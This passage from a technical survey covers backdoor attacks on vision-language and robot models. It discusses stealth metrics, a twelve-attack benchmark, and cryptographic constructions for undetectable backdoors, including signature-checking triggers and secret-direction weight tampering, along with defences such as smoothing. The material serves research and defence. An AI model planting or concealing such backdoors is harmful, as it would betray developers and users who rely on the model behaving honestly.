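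They also tested a filter that rejects movements ending more than 10 centimetres from the target. The filter cut the fixed-pose attack's success rate from 100% to 17.8%, but the attack that makes the gripper miss slightly still succeeded 82.2% of the time. A movement can therefore pass a check on where the arm ends up and still ruin the task.

These measurements mostly concern triggered runs. None of the studies seems to have compared the paths or timing of a backdoored robot and an unattacked one on clean tasks, so the backdoor could have made the robot's movements slower or less smooth without changing its reported clean performance. None reports contact force, which the seven-number action does not include. Measuring it would take a sensor on the arm or a force reading from the simulator.

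## How stealth is measured, and what a common test found

Researchers may call a backdoor stealthy because the model performs normally on clean inputs, because the attacker's behaviour appears only when the trigger is present, because people cannot see the trigger, or because the triggered answer looks plausible. An attack can do well on one of these criteria and badly on another, so each needs its own measure.

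### Scores on clean captions and answers

CIDEr, the usual measure for captions, compares the model's caption with several that people wrote for the same image. It counts the runs of one to four words that they share. A run that is rare in the dataset counts for more, so "frisbee" matters more than "in a". The formula, as given in *Vision-Based Natural Language Scene Understanding for Autonomous Driving* (2026), amounts to

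CIDEr(c) = (1/m) Σⱼ ¼ Σₙ cos( gₙ(c), gₙ(sⱼ) ),

where c is the model's caption, s₁ to sₘ are the human ones, and n goes from 1 to 4. The vector gₙ has one entry for each possible run of n words:

entry = (share of the caption's runs) × log( number of images / number of images whose human captions contain the run ).

The commonly used version multiplies the result, so scores above 100 are normal. It also penalises captions that are much longer or shorter than the human ones.

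*CIDEr* (2014), which introduced the measure, found a correlation of 0.98 between the measure's ranking of captioning systems and people's ranking. The comparison covered a handful of quite different systems, so it is weak evidence that a gap of two or three points between nearly identical models would matter to a reader.

CIDEr also compares wording, not facts. The caption "a brown dog catches a red frisbee in a park" contains 34 runs of one to four words, and replacing "dog" with either "cat" or "puppy" changes 9 of them. A false statement and a harmless synonym therefore lower the score by similar amounts, unless one of the human captions contains "puppy".

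For questions, most researchers use the VQA score. Ten people have answered each question in advance, and a model's answer a earns

score(a) = min( number of people who gave a / 3, 1 ).

An answer that three or more people gave gets full marks. This works for answers like "two" or "green", but a correct full-sentence answer can score zero because it matches nobody's wording.

### False activation

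The false activation rate measures how often a model produces the attacker's text on clean inputs, which may barely affect its clean scores. When Lyu and colleagues trained a model with only the ordinary objective, it put the attacker's text into 63% of its captions for clean Flickr8k images, yet its CIDEr score was within two points of the unattacked model's. The loss is surprisingly small, since the researchers report leaving the attacker's text in when they scored clean captions.

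BadNets showed the opposite pattern on the same dataset, never activating by mistake but more than halving the clean CIDEr score. A good clean score and a low false activation rate are therefore both needed to show that the model still works and the backdoor stays hidden.

The rate depends on which clean inputs the researchers choose. Random photographs rarely contain anything like the trigger, so a backdoor that also reacts to patterns similar to it can still score 0%. A search for an exact phrase will also miss variants of it.

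### Visibility of the trigger

Three measures compare a triggered image with its original. The simplest, peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), depends only on the size of the change:

PSNR = 20 log₁₀( 255 / d ),

where d is the root-mean-square change in pixel value. The result is in decibels, and higher means more alike. A trigger that never changes a value by more than 8 levels scores at least 30.

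PSNR doesn't depend on where the change falls. Suppose an attacker pastes a 30-by-30-pixel patch onto a 336-by-336-pixel image, changing the values under it by 80 levels. Anyone would see the patch, but it covers only 0.8% of the image, so PSNR is about 31. FreqDoor's default trigger, a faint alteration over the whole image, scores about 28.

The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares small windows of the two images, x and y, and averages the results. For each window,

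SSIM = (2μₓμᵧ + c₁)(2σₓᵧ + c₂) / [ (μₓ² + μᵧ² + c₁)(σₓ² + σᵧ² + c₂) ].

The μ terms are average brightness, the σ² terms are variances, σₓᵧ is the covariance, and the constants c₁ and c₂ prevent division by numbers close to zero. Identical images score 1. SSIM is better than PSNR at recognising a change of texture, but averaging over windows also hides small patches. With windows 11 pixels wide, the patch above would leave over 98% of them untouched.

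LPIPS runs both images through a trained neural network φ and compares the features it computes at several layers:

LPIPS = Σ over layers of the average of ‖ w ⊙ ( φ(x) − φ(y) ) ‖².

The average runs over positions in the image, and the weights w come from people's judgements of which pictures look more alike. Identical images score 0. LPIPS scores stay low for some changes that people ignore, but LPIPS uses a neural network to compare images, and small alterations can mislead neural networks.

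PSNR and SSIM can disagree about which of two triggers is fainter. Prodhan and colleagues trained models on FreqDoor's default trigger and then varied the trigger at the time of use:

| Trigger | PSNR | SSIM | Success, LLaVA | Success, InstructBLIP | Success, BLIP-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faintest | 33 | 0.93 | 20% | 32% | 24% |
| Default | 28 | 0.90 | 47% | 84% | 90% |
| Stronger | 24 | 0.86 | 55% | 94% | 99% |
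| Strongest | 21 | 0.80 | 54% | 92% | 99% |
| Low frequencies only | 29 | 0.96 | 55% | 50% | 56% |
| Middle frequencies only | 46 | 0.99 | 0% | 4% | 1% |

The low-frequency trigger is less visible than the faintest full trigger by SSIM, but more visible by PSNR. It also worked at least about twice as often on two of the three models, so the apparent trade-off an attacker faces between strength and visibility depends on the measure.

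All three measures need the original image, which someone checking a dataset usually doesn't have. As with CBV, that person cares whether the picture looks natural. The direct test would be to show people a mix of clean and triggered images and ask them to pick out the altered ones.

A trigger that people can't see may still be easy for a program to find. Prodhan and colleagues ran Beatrix, a detector that looks for unusual correlations among a model's internal activations, on FreqDoor's images. When set to flag 5% of clean images, it caught 58% of the triggered ones on BLIP-2 and 22% on InstructBLIP. On LLaVA it caught 5%, which is no better than chance.

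### Plausibility of the triggered answer

Researchers usually measure the plausibility of a triggered answer as in the tests of TrojVLM and VLOOD, by removing the attacker's text and scoring what remains. The score therefore excludes the text that might make a reader suspicious.

The method also doesn't suit attacks that change a word. In one published example, a backdoored model was asked what had stopped at an intersection and replied, "The banana is stopped at a traffic light." The sentence is fluent and most of its words fit the picture, so a measure based on shared words would give it partial credit, even though no reader would believe it. Swapping one make of car for another would score about the same and might fool nearly everyone.

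A better test would show people the answer together with the picture and ask whether anything seemed wrong. The human ratings of coherence and relevance in the Shadowcast study came fairly close, but most backdoor papers report nothing similar.

### Twelve attacks under the same conditions

The banana example comes from *BackdoorVLM*, a benchmark published in November 2025. Earlier backdoor studies used different models, data and assumptions about the attacker's powers, so their results were hard to compare. The benchmark tested twelve attacks with the same procedure. It reports clean performance, false activation and attack success, but not how visible the triggers were or how plausible the answers were.

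The researchers fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 20,000 clean examples plus about 200 poisoned ones (roughly 1%). They trained the language model and the adapter and left the image encoder frozen. Three attacks used an odd word, several odd words or a whole sentence as text triggers. Four paired text with an image trigger. The other five used only images. One of these added a small patch of noise, another laid a faint picture of Hello Kitty over the whole image, and a third, Shadowcast, had no trigger.

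The attacker aimed to make the model do one of five things: refuse the request, add the attacker's sentence to the end of its answer, comply with a harmful request, call a car a banana, or answer as if the picture were the Mona Lisa. The table gives attack success rates on LLaVA.

| Aim | Three text triggers, 1% poisoned | Small patch, 1% poisoned | Small patch, 5% poisoned | Patch and odd word, 1% poisoned |
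|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 100% | 0% | 99.0% | 100% |
| Add a sentence | 100% | 0% | 98.3% | 99.2% |
| Comply with harm | 99.7–99.9% | 32.3% | 99.7% | 99.9% |
| Call a car a banana | 53–73% | 17.1% | 71.7% | 77.5% |
| See the Mona Lisa | 98.1–99.7% | 0.6% | 65.4% | 98.7% |

Text triggers worked nearly every time except when the aim was to swap concepts. On Qwen2.5-VL, they succeeded at swapping 18% to 78% of the time, compared with at least 97.6% for every other aim. Swapping is probably harder because the model has to describe the scene while changing one concept in it, whereas a refusal is the same sentence every time.

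The small patch mostly failed at 1%, and its effect was even smaller than the table suggests. Models with this backdoor complied with 32.3% of harmful requests when the patch was present and 26.1% when it was absent, so the patch added only about 6 percentage points. The original LLaVA, before any fine-tuning, complied with 35.6% by the same test.

By contrast, the LLaVA models backdoored with a text trigger never complied with harmful requests unless the trigger was present. Their training data included refusals of such requests without the trigger, to keep the backdoor specific to it. These models would have scored as safer than the original on an ordinary safety test.

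The Hello Kitty overlay did much better than the patch at 1%, succeeding 70% to 97% of the time on LLaVA and 30% to 72% on Qwen2.5-VL, but it also changes every part of the image. The benchmark uses the same poisoning rate for every attack but doesn't control for how visible the triggers are, so its ranking partly favors attacks with conspicuous triggers.

Another image trigger, a wave pattern over the whole picture, failed for most attack goals when 1% of the training examples were poisoned. At 5%, the same pattern succeeded 66% to nearly 100% of the time on LLaVA, so the failures at 1% seem more simply explained by too few poisoned examples. *BackdoorVLM* attributes them to the models' robustness to triggers in an image's frequencies, which is doubtful given the success at 5%.

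### When a trigger has two halves

In the benchmark, one half of a paired trigger was usually enough to activate the backdoor, even though requiring both halves is what should make a paired trigger stealthier than a single one. LLaVA refused 100% of the time with the patch and the odd word together, 100% of the time with the word alone, and never with the patch alone. Across all the paired attacks and both models, the image half alone succeeded at most 11.2% of the time.

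The researchers conclude that these models give more weight to text than to images. This may be true, but the experiment doesn't isolate that effect. Three of the four paired attacks used a small patch as the image half of the trigger, and an ordinary patch barely works alone at this poisoning rate. If one half of a trigger is hard to learn, a model will rely on the other half, even if it doesn't generally give more weight to that kind of input. Pairing the odd word with the Hello Kitty overlay would have been a fairer test.

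The researchers also added training examples that contained only one half of the trigger and had normal answers. For one attack, VL-Trojan, this made LLaVA require both halves. The text alone then produced a refusal 9.3% of the time, and the full trigger 98.8%. With the plain patch and odd word, the text alone still produced a refusal 79.1% of the time, and the full trigger 81.7%. A model can therefore learn to require both halves, but an attacker can't assume that it has. Measuring false activation on ordinary inputs wouldn't reveal the difference, since those contain neither half.

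### Shadowcast, BadVision and BadToken tested again

Shadowcast scored 0% on both models. *BackdoorVLM* explains that the attack's designers meant it for swaps between similar concepts, such as one politician for another, whereas a car and a banana are very different.

The benchmark's own training data may also have contributed to the result. For concept swaps, the researchers included correctly described examples of the original concept, to stop the model from confusing cars with bananas when no trigger was present. Shadowcast is designed to make the model misidentify ordinary pictures of cars, so these examples would have worked against it if its training set included them. The amount of poison is a less likely cause, since the benchmark used 200 poisoned pairs, four times the number that had been enough in the original study, although the clean data was also nearly six times as large.

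Other teams tested their own versions of Shadowcast and got very different results. Guo and colleagues measured success rates of 56% to 66% for a swap from "person" to "dog". Lyu and colleagues measured 100% on captions, but their version ruined the rest of the caption. Its scores on triggered images from two datasets were identical to those of an attack with a fixed answer, so it probably gave a fixed answer too. These results are better evidence of how each team adapted Shadowcast than of how well the original works.

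In the benchmark, BadVision, the attack on the image encoder, made LLaVA describe the Mona Lisa 52.7% of the time, compared with the 100% Liu and Zhang had reported. Simply fine-tuning the encoder on poisoned examples worked 85.6% of the time. The benchmark used the official code, but reportedly with one image trigger for all methods. If that included BadVision, the attack was tested without the optimised trigger it depends on.

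In a later test, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) got closer to the original result, measuring 96.9% for BadVision before applying any defence (*Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions*). They also found false alarms on 14 of 512 clean images (2.7%), whereas Liu and Zhang had found none in 2,000.

BadToken did worse. It made LLaVA refuse 99.9% of the time, but for the concept swap it produced "banana" in 25.7% of answers with the trigger and 20.3% without it. The VQA score was about 65, compared with 72.4 for similar training without BadToken's extra terms, which are supposed to protect clean performance. Guo and colleagues found the attack much stronger. It succeeded 93.3% of the time on LLaVA captions, and the score on clean questions fell from 78.2% to 75.4%. The benchmark kept BadToken's original balance between terms but changed the trigger and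 other training settings, and its researchers acknowledge that such methods need their own settings. Poorly suited settings seem a more likely explanation for the weak results than a basic flaw in the attack.

### Choosing the baseline

In *BackdoorVLM*, LLaVA scored 76.7 on VQA and 106.1 on CIDEr before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on data with 1% poison, it scored about 75.2 on VQA and about 126 on CIDEr. If these scores are taken at face value, the backdoor made the model slightly worse at answering questions and much better at writing captions.

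Qwen2.5-VL's results show why this reading is wrong. Its CIDEr score rose from 37.6 to about 138, but the attack did not cause the rise. Fine-tuning on COCO captions taught the model to write in the short style of COCO's human captions. According to the benchmark, CIDEr can shift a good deal when a model's answering style changes.

The change in score has two parts:

backdoored − original = (clean fine-tuned − original) + (backdoored − clean fine-tuned).

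The first bracket is the effect of ordinary fine-tuning, and only the second is the effect of the attack. Measuring the attack's effect requires a model that starts from the same weights and is trained the same way on the same clean data, without the poison. The benchmark doesn't report results for such a model, so its figures can't separate the two effects.

All 51 poisoned LLaVA models in the main comparison had VQA scores between 75.1 and 75.3, including those in which the small patch had failed to plant a backdoor. If the backdoors had caused the 1.5-point loss, the models without one should have lost less. Ordinary fine-tuning therefore seems the more likely cause.

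The right baseline depends on what the victim would otherwise have used. BadVision replaces an encoder and involves no training on captions, so it should be compared with the original LLaVA. In the benchmark, its CIDEr score was 105.4, just below the original's 106.1. BadVision was therefore probably among the best attacks at preserving captions, although it looks like the worst next to the others in the same table, most of which scored around 120 or more.

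Guo and colleagues seem to have used a fine-tuned baseline. They list CIDEr scores of 131.2 for LLaVA and 140.3 for Qwen2.5-VL without an attack, far above the benchmark's scores for the same models before fine-tuning. If so, TrojVLM lowered LLaVA's CIDEr score by about 10 points and its question-answering score by nearly 8 percentage points. The TrojVLM paper had reported little or no loss in its own tests on BLIP-2.

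### Whether a gap of 1.5 points could be chance

*BackdoorVLM* doesn't state how many questions it used. Suppose there were 5,000, and treat each answer as simply right or wrong. With about 76% correct, the standard error of one score is

√( 0.76 × 0.24 / 5,000 ) = 0.6 percentage points.

The standard error of the difference between two independent scores is √2 times that of a single score, or 0.85 points. The 95% margin is then about 1.7 points, so a gap of 1.5 points could be due to chance. On the full VQAv2 validation set, which has more than 200,000 questions, the margin would be about a quarter of a point, well below the 1.5-point gap.

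This calculation wastes information, because both models answer the same questions. Many questions are easy or hard for both and tell us nothing about the difference. Let b be the number that only the original model gets right, and c the number that only the backdoored model gets right. Then

difference = (b − c) / n, with standard error ≈ √(b + c) / n.

A gap of 1.5 points on 5,000 questions means that b exceeds c by 75. If b is 250 and c is 175, the standard error is 0.41 points, and the gap is more than three and a half times that. This indicates a real difference between the same two scores that earlier looked compatible with chance. Few papers report b and c, although anyone with the models' answers can count them.

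Many tests are much smaller. Yang and colleagues used 512 images per setting, which gives a margin of error of about 4 points on a single VQA score. *Context-Shielded Backdoor Attack against Large Vision-Language Models* (November 2026) measured clean captions on 768 images, while COCO's validation set has 5,000.

More test questions don't remove the variation between training runs. Yang and colleagues report three results for what appears to be the same BadNets attack on LLaVA, with clean CIDEr scores of 112.7, 121.5 and 123.1. When they raised the poisoning rate in steps from 0% to 70%, the clean score varied between 121.5 and 127.8 without a trend, and the model with 30% poison scored higher than the one with none. Given this variation, a difference of three or four CIDEr points between single runs is weak evidence of whether the attack changed clean performance. Estimating its real effect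 would take several clean and several backdoored runs.

### When clean performance collapses

Some losses are too large for these doubts to matter. In October 2026, Yang and colleagues published clean scores for six attacks on two models, and scores for models fine-tuned without poison. They used CIDEr scores for captions and VQA scores for questions. Among the attacks, WaNet slightly warps the picture as its trigger, and ISSBA hides a different faint pattern in each image.

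| Model and task | No poison | BadNets | Blended | WaNet | ISSBA | TrojVLM | VLOOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA, captions | 125.2 | 121.5 | 130.0 | 121.5 | 126.7 | 107.7 | 117.4 |
| LLaVA, questions | 71.0 | 76.9 | 67.8 | 76.1 | 66.4 | 75.4 | 70.2 |
| Qwen3-VL, captions | 67.6 | 70.9 | 67.9 | 68.0 | 66.0 | 79.2 | 25.0 |
| Qwen3-VL, questions | 84.2 | 84.2 | 83.6 | 84.9 | 83.1 | 83.7 | 85.3 |

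Most of the differences are small or go in both directions. The exception is VLOOD, which scored 25.0 on Qwen3-VL captions, compared with 66 to 79 for the other attacks and 67.6 without poison. Its backdoor worked 99.8% of the time. In the original tests on BLIP-2, VLOOD had preserved clean COCO captions.

Yang and colleagues blame the extra terms in VLOOD's training objective for damaging the model's ability to write captions, and expect that a developer would reject such a model. Unlike VLOOD's designers, who used a different dataset, they took the poisoned examples from the training data. They also poisoned 20% of the examples in this setting because lower rates had not produced a strong enough attack.

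Part of the fall may be due to the style of the captions. One of VLOOD's loss terms keeps the model's clean outputs close to those of a copy without the backdoor, which Lyu and colleagues had first fine-tuned on clean captions. If the new test used Qwen3-VL as released, which tends to write long captions, the term would have preserved their length, and CIDEr would have penalised it. The normal score on questions fits this explanation, since a model that could no longer interpret images should have done badly there too. Reading a few dozen of the captions would help to test the explanation, as would the CIDEr score of the released Qwen3-VL, which the paper doesn't give.

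## Why tests on clean inputs cannot rule out a backdoor

A collapse in clean captions like VLOOD's is easy to notice, but a backdoor that activates only on rare inputs hardly affects clean scores.

### How little a rare trigger moves the score

Let f be an honest model and f′ a backdoored one. On any input where they give the same output, both are right or both are wrong. Their accuracies can therefore differ only because of inputs on which their outputs differ:

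difference in accuracy ≤ P( f(x) ≠ f′(x) ).

The same bound holds for the average of any score between 0 and 1, such as the VQA score.

Suppose the two models differ only when a trigger is present, and triggers occur naturally in one input per million. The backdoor then changes accuracy by at most 0.0001 percentage points. The probability that 5,000 random test inputs include at least one trigger is

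1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^5,000 ≈ 0.5%.

A developer would need about 3 million test inputs to have a 95% chance of encountering a trigger. If the model normally gets 24% of its answers wrong, the one suspicious answer would be among some 720,000 ordinary mistakes.

The bound means that two models that rarely disagree must have similar accuracy, but models with similar accuracy can still disagree often. If each is right 76% of the time and they never get the same question wrong, they give different answers to 48% of the questions. Unlike the one-in-a-million example, training the backdoors in earlier sections also changed some answers on clean inputs.

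A trigger's natural rarity does not limit the harm, because the attacker chooses when it appears. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a loan classifier. The company plants a backdoor, then charges loan applicants to learn which minor digits of the requested amount to change so that the classifier approves the loan. Such applications might never turn up in the bank's test data, yet the bank could lose money on every loan approved this way. Random testing estimates how a model behaves on inputs like the test data, but an attacker can submit other inputs.

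### Defining undetectability

A tester can search for a trigger with a detector such as DECREE instead of sampling inputs at random, and a tester who has the weights can examine those as well. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues asked whether an attacker could defeat every practical test, including tests nobody has invented yet.

They describe a backdoor as two algorithms. One replaces honest training and produces a classifier h′ together with a secret key. The other uses the key to turn an input x into a nearby input x′ that h′ puts in the opposite class. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient tester can tell h′ from a classifier h produced by honest training. In symbols, for every efficient tester A that outputs 0 or 1, the difference between

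P( A outputs 1 when given h ) and P( A outputs 1 when given h′ )

is negligible. "Efficient" means that the tester's running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n, a security parameter that sets the strength of the cryptography. "Negligible" means that the difference eventually shrinks faster than 1/n, 1/n² or any other fixed power of 1/n.

The definition has three versions, which differ in the tester's access to the model. Black-box undetectability holds against testers who can only submit inputs and see the outputs. White-box undetectability holds even against testers who have the complete description of the model, including its weights. (Earlier sections used "black-box" and "white-box" to describe what an attacker knows, but here they describe what the tester can see.) The third version covers testers who see only average statistics, such as the expected loss. This is the weakest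 access of the three, and a benchmark score on clean inputs provides only this kind of access.

### A trigger that requires a secret key

The black-box construction works for any classifier. Goldwasser and colleagues introduce it with a simpler version based on a checksum. The attacker divides the input's values into n groups and adds a small circuit to the network. The circuit checks whether the number of non-negative values in each group is odd or even, and compares the results with a secret list. If all n match, the circuit overrides the network's output. With n = 2,048, a given input matches a randomly chosen list with probability 2^−2,048, but the attacker can make any input match by flipping the sign of at most one value per group. But anyone who can read the network can find the list and use it.

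Digital signatures remove this weakness. A signature scheme has a secret key for signing messages and a public key for checking signatures. Without the secret key, no efficient algorithm can produce a valid signature on a new message, even after seeing many signed ones. The attacker puts only the public key in the model and treats each input as having three parts: the content w, one bit y for the desired output, and a space σ for a signature. The backdoored model is

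h′(w, y, σ) = (−1)^y if σ is a valid signature of (w, y),

h′(w, y, σ) = h(w, y, σ) otherwise.

The clean and backdoored models differ only on validly signed inputs, so a tester would have to forge a signature to find an input that separates them. Even a tester who chooses each query based on earlier answers learns nothing about the backdoor. Seeing inputs that the attacker has signed doesn't help anyone make new ones, a property that Goldwasser and colleagues call non-replicability. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Most of modern cryptography depends on the same assumption.

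An image has plenty of room for a signature. A 336-by-336-pixel image contains 338,688 values, so hiding 2,048 bits in their lowest digits would change at most 0.6% of them, each by one level, which nobody would see. Resizing or compressing the image would probably destroy the signature, though the researchers note that error-correcting codes could make the trigger less fragile.

A tester who reads the weights may still notice the circuit that checks signatures. The tester could not activate the backdoor, but could refuse to use the model. So although the construction is black-box undetectable, there is no proof that it is white-box undetectable.

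Fine-tuning may not remove the backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that an attacker can rewrite any neural network so that gradient descent, the usual training method, never changes it. The rewritten network outputs the majority vote of three copies of the original. Changing one weight slightly can affect only one copy, which the other two outvote, so gradient descent finds no change that would help. A developer would presumably become suspicious if fine-tuning had no effect at all, so the result is more worrying in theory than in practice.

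### Hiding a backdoor from someone who reads the weights

The white-box result covers a much narrower class of models, which use random Fourier features. Such a model has one hidden layer of m units and computes

h(x) = sign( Σᵢ wᵢ cos( 2π( ⟨gᵢ, x⟩ + bᵢ ) ) ).

Here ⟨gᵢ, x⟩ is the inner product, which multiplies matching entries of the two vectors and adds up the results. The vectors gᵢ come from a Gaussian distribution and the offsets bᵢ are also random. Training sets only the weights wᵢ.

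The attacker picks a secret vector s and draws each gᵢ from a slightly different distribution, in which ⟨gᵢ, s⟩ is always very close to a whole number plus one half. Adding s to an input then shifts every cosine by about half a cycle:

cos( 2π( ⟨gᵢ, x + s⟩ + bᵢ ) ) ≈ −cos( 2π( ⟨gᵢ, x⟩ + bᵢ ) ).

Every term in the sum changes sign, so the classification flips unless the sum was extremely close to zero. The secret vector changes only a small share of the input's values.

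To detect the backdoor, a tester would have to notice that the gᵢ lie in thin, evenly spaced layers in one unknown direction. This is a version of the Continuous Learning With Errors problem, which other researchers had proved to be at least as hard as certain problems about finding short vectors in lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions). Cryptographers use the same lattice problems to design encryption meant to withstand quantum computers, so an efficient test for this backdoor would also be a breakthrough against that encryption.

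The attacker tampers only with the random numbers and otherwise trains honestly on the client's data. A proof that the training program ran correctly would therefore not reveal the attack unless it also covered the source of randomness. One weakness of the attack is that anyone who sees an input before and after activation can subtract one from the other to get s, and then activate the backdoor on any input.

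Goldwasser and colleagues give a similar construction for networks with one hidden layer of random ReLU units, which output zero for negative sums. Its security relies on the assumed difficulty of sparse PCA, the problem of detecting slight excess variation along an unknown direction that involves only a few coordinates. Both constructions keep the hidden layer random, whereas developers normally train every layer of a modern network. The researchers leave open whether such a backdoor could survive further training.

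### Obfuscated networks and language models

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) extends white-box undetectability to networks trained by any method, provided the developer obfuscates the network before releasing it. Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it behaves the same but nobody can understand how it works. A company might do this to protect trade secrets or private training data. The proof assumes one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation, a strong form of obfuscation in which no efficient tester, given an obfuscated program, can tell which of two equivalent programs of the same size it came from. The backdoor is also non-replicable, unlike the one for random Fourier features.

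For language models, the attacker can't hide a signature in the low digits of the input, because text has none. Kalavasis and colleagues instead assume access to a steganographic function, which hides a message inside ordinary-looking text.

They describe their constructions as purely theoretical, and indistinguishability obfuscation is still far too slow for real networks. The guarantee also compares a backdoored obfuscated model only with an honest obfuscated one, so it does not cover models released with ordinary, readable weights, such as the open models in earlier sections.

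### Sparse secrets in pretrained classifiers

Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, published in May, came closer to the networks people use. Their attack, called Sparse Backdoor, starts from a finished image classifier whose encoder feeds one or more fully connected layers. The attacker chooses a secret direction s that involves only a few of the encoder's output values. The attacker then optimises a faint image trigger that pushes the output along s, and changes some columns w of the later layers to

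w′ = w + η + ξ·s,

where η is random Gaussian noise and ξ is a random number. The last part carries the trigger's signal forward to the attacker's chosen class, and the noise hides it.

The theorem compares the backdoored model with a reference version that has the noise but not the last part. Telling the two apart is at least as hard as sparse PCA. Under a further condition on how confidently the original model classifies its inputs, the reference gives the same label as the original on every input. The researchers argue that a sound detector must therefore accept the reference as clean, so it can't reliably reject the backdoored model.

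This is weaker than showing that the backdoored model looks like an ordinary trained one. If honest publishers don't add Gaussian noise to their weights, a platform could reject every model that shows signs of it. That policy would reject some harmless models but might still be a good one. The definition of undetectability is also looser than the 2022 one, because it only requires the tester's advantage to approach zero as the layers get wider, however slowly.

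Choudhary and colleagues also tested the attack on three types of network and three image collections. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, it succeeded 99.5% of the time on a simple convolutional network, 93.5% on ResNet-18 and 99.6% on a small vision transformer. Three existing detectors scored an average of 0.12 on a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect detection.

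Clean accuracy fell by 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points, which is hard to reconcile with the theorem. If the reference model behaves exactly like the original, a tester who knew the original's accuracy could detect the larger drops with an ordinary benchmark. If the noise itself caused the drop, the reference model is not equivalent to the original, although the proof requires it to be. The theorem concerns layers that grow without limit, so these results do not refute it, but they suggest that the guarantee may not hold for networks of this size.

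### A working implementation for random Fourier features

Collins, Cumberland and colleagues built the 2022 construction with standard Python libraries in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (September 2026). Their main test used inputs with 64 values, a secret involving 10 of them, and 1,200 random features. Accuracy on clean inputs was 68.8% with the backdoor and 68.4% without it.

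Adding the secret vector flipped 87% of predictions at first. The researchers traced the shortfall to a setting that let the inner products differ too much from one half. With a stricter setting, it flipped at least 99.8%.

A random vector of the same kind also flipped about 49% of predictions, roughly the rate expected by chance. The model was therefore unstable under any change of this size, while the real key flipped predictions reliably. A bank that tested its classifier with random changes would have found the same instability in a model of this type with no backdoor.

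Six statistical tests found no significant difference between the backdoored and clean models in either weights or outputs. Collins and colleagues also compared two clean models and again found no difference. This shows only that the tests don't raise false alarms, although the researchers present it as a check that the tests were powerful enough. Running the same tests on a crude backdoor that they ought to catch would have been more informative.

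The researchers warn that the small dimensions they used are no evidence of cryptographic hardness. A better test might well break a secret of this size. They also point out a risk for the attacker that the theorem doesn't cover. Every use of the backdoor adds the same vector, so someone who kept a log of inputs might notice the repetition even if they could learn nothing from the model itself.

### Theorems, experiments and multimodal models

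| Work | Models | Tester's access | Assumption | Type of result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, signatures | Any classifier | Queries | One-way functions | Theorem |
| Same paper, Fourier features | One random hidden layer | Weights | Lattice problems | Theorem |
| Same paper, ReLU | One random hidden layer | Weights | Sparse PCA | Theorem |
| Kalavasis and colleagues | Obfuscated networks, with an extension to language models | Weights | Obfuscation and one-way functions; steganography for text | Theorem |
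| Choudhary and colleagues | Pretrained image classifiers | Weights | Sparse PCA | Theorem and experiments |
| Collins and colleagues | Random Fourier features | Weights and queries | Lattice problems, not tested | Experiment |

None of these results covers a model that combines images with text or actions. The signature construction would be the easiest to extend, since a program could check the low digits of an image's pixel values for a signature and return any sentence the attacker wanted. Sparse Backdoor might extend to an adapter, which is often a small stack of fully connected layers, but its proof is for a final layer that chooses among classes. Both extensions seem plausible, but neither has a published proof.

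### Limits of the theorems

The theorems show that undetectable backdoors can exist, not that every backdoor is undetectable. Most attacks in this report work by training on triggered examples, which does not hide the backdoor behind a hard mathematical problem. Goldwasser and colleagues say that backdoors planted by poisoning "likely fail to be undetectable", because earlier defences had found statistical traces of them. Huang and colleagues used one such trace when they picked out poisoned images by their isolated embeddings, and the next section describes traces in fine-tuned weights.

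An attacker who can only poison data would also struggle to use these constructions, because the network would have to learn to verify digital signatures from examples, which seems far beyond ordinary training. A network learns a yellow square trigger easily because the square is a simple visual pattern, but this also helps detectors that search for such patterns.

The definition also leaves out evidence that a real defender might have, such as the official file's hash, which exposes any replacement. A client who suspects the trainer could ask for proof that the training was honest. For the Fourier construction, the client would have to supply the random numbers, get proof that the trainer drew them properly, or have several parties generate them together. Proving that training was honest takes much more computing than the training itself, and it works only if the client has specified the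 training method, which is unlikely if the client hired the trainer for its expertise.

The theorems show that no efficient test can rule out every kind of backdoor in every model, though a defender can still rule out particular kinds. Suppose a training method produced classifiers with no adversarial examples, meaning that no small change to an input ever misled them. An attacker could plant an undetectable backdoor in such a classifier, so that every input had a nearby version that misled it. Any efficient test that approved the honestly trained classifier would almost always approve the backdoored one too.

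### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A defender may be able to remove a backdoor without knowing whether there is one. The 2022 paper proposes smoothing, in which the defender adds random noise to the input many times and averages the model's outputs:

h_smooth(x) = average of h(x + t), with t drawn from a Gaussian of standard deviation σ.

For outputs between −1 and 1, Goldwasser and colleagues prove that

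difference between h_smooth(x) and h_smooth(x′) ≤ (3.84/σ) · ‖x − x′‖.

A trigger much smaller than the noise used in smoothing therefore can't change the output much, whatever the attacker has done to the model. Smoothing also adds an error of at most 2Lσ√d, where d is the number of input values and L measures how fast the true answer can change as the input changes. This bound assumes that the inputs are spread evenly over some region.

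For images, the guarantee is very weak. If a trigger changes each of the 150,528 values in a small image by 8 levels, keeping the output from moving by more than 0.25 requires, under this formula, noise with a standard deviation about 187 times the entire range of pixel values. The formula isn't tight, but no refinement would reduce the noise to a usable level. Smoothing might still stop some triggers in practice, especially fragile ones, but an attacker who knows the noise level can plant a backdoor that responds to larger changes.

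In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) compare their defense to washing hands, which removes germs without anyone having to see them. Their method queries the model at random points away from the suspicious input and works out the answer from those, whereas smoothing queries it near that input, where the attacker may have corrupted every answer.

For example, a user can get correct sums from a program that adds wrongly on a random 15% of inputs, without learning which inputs those are. To add x and y, the user picks a random number u, uses the program to compute x + u and y − u, and then uses it again to add the two results, so that u cancels out. All three steps succeed about 61% of the time (0.85³), so repeating the procedure with new values of u and taking the most common answer gives the right sum almost every time.

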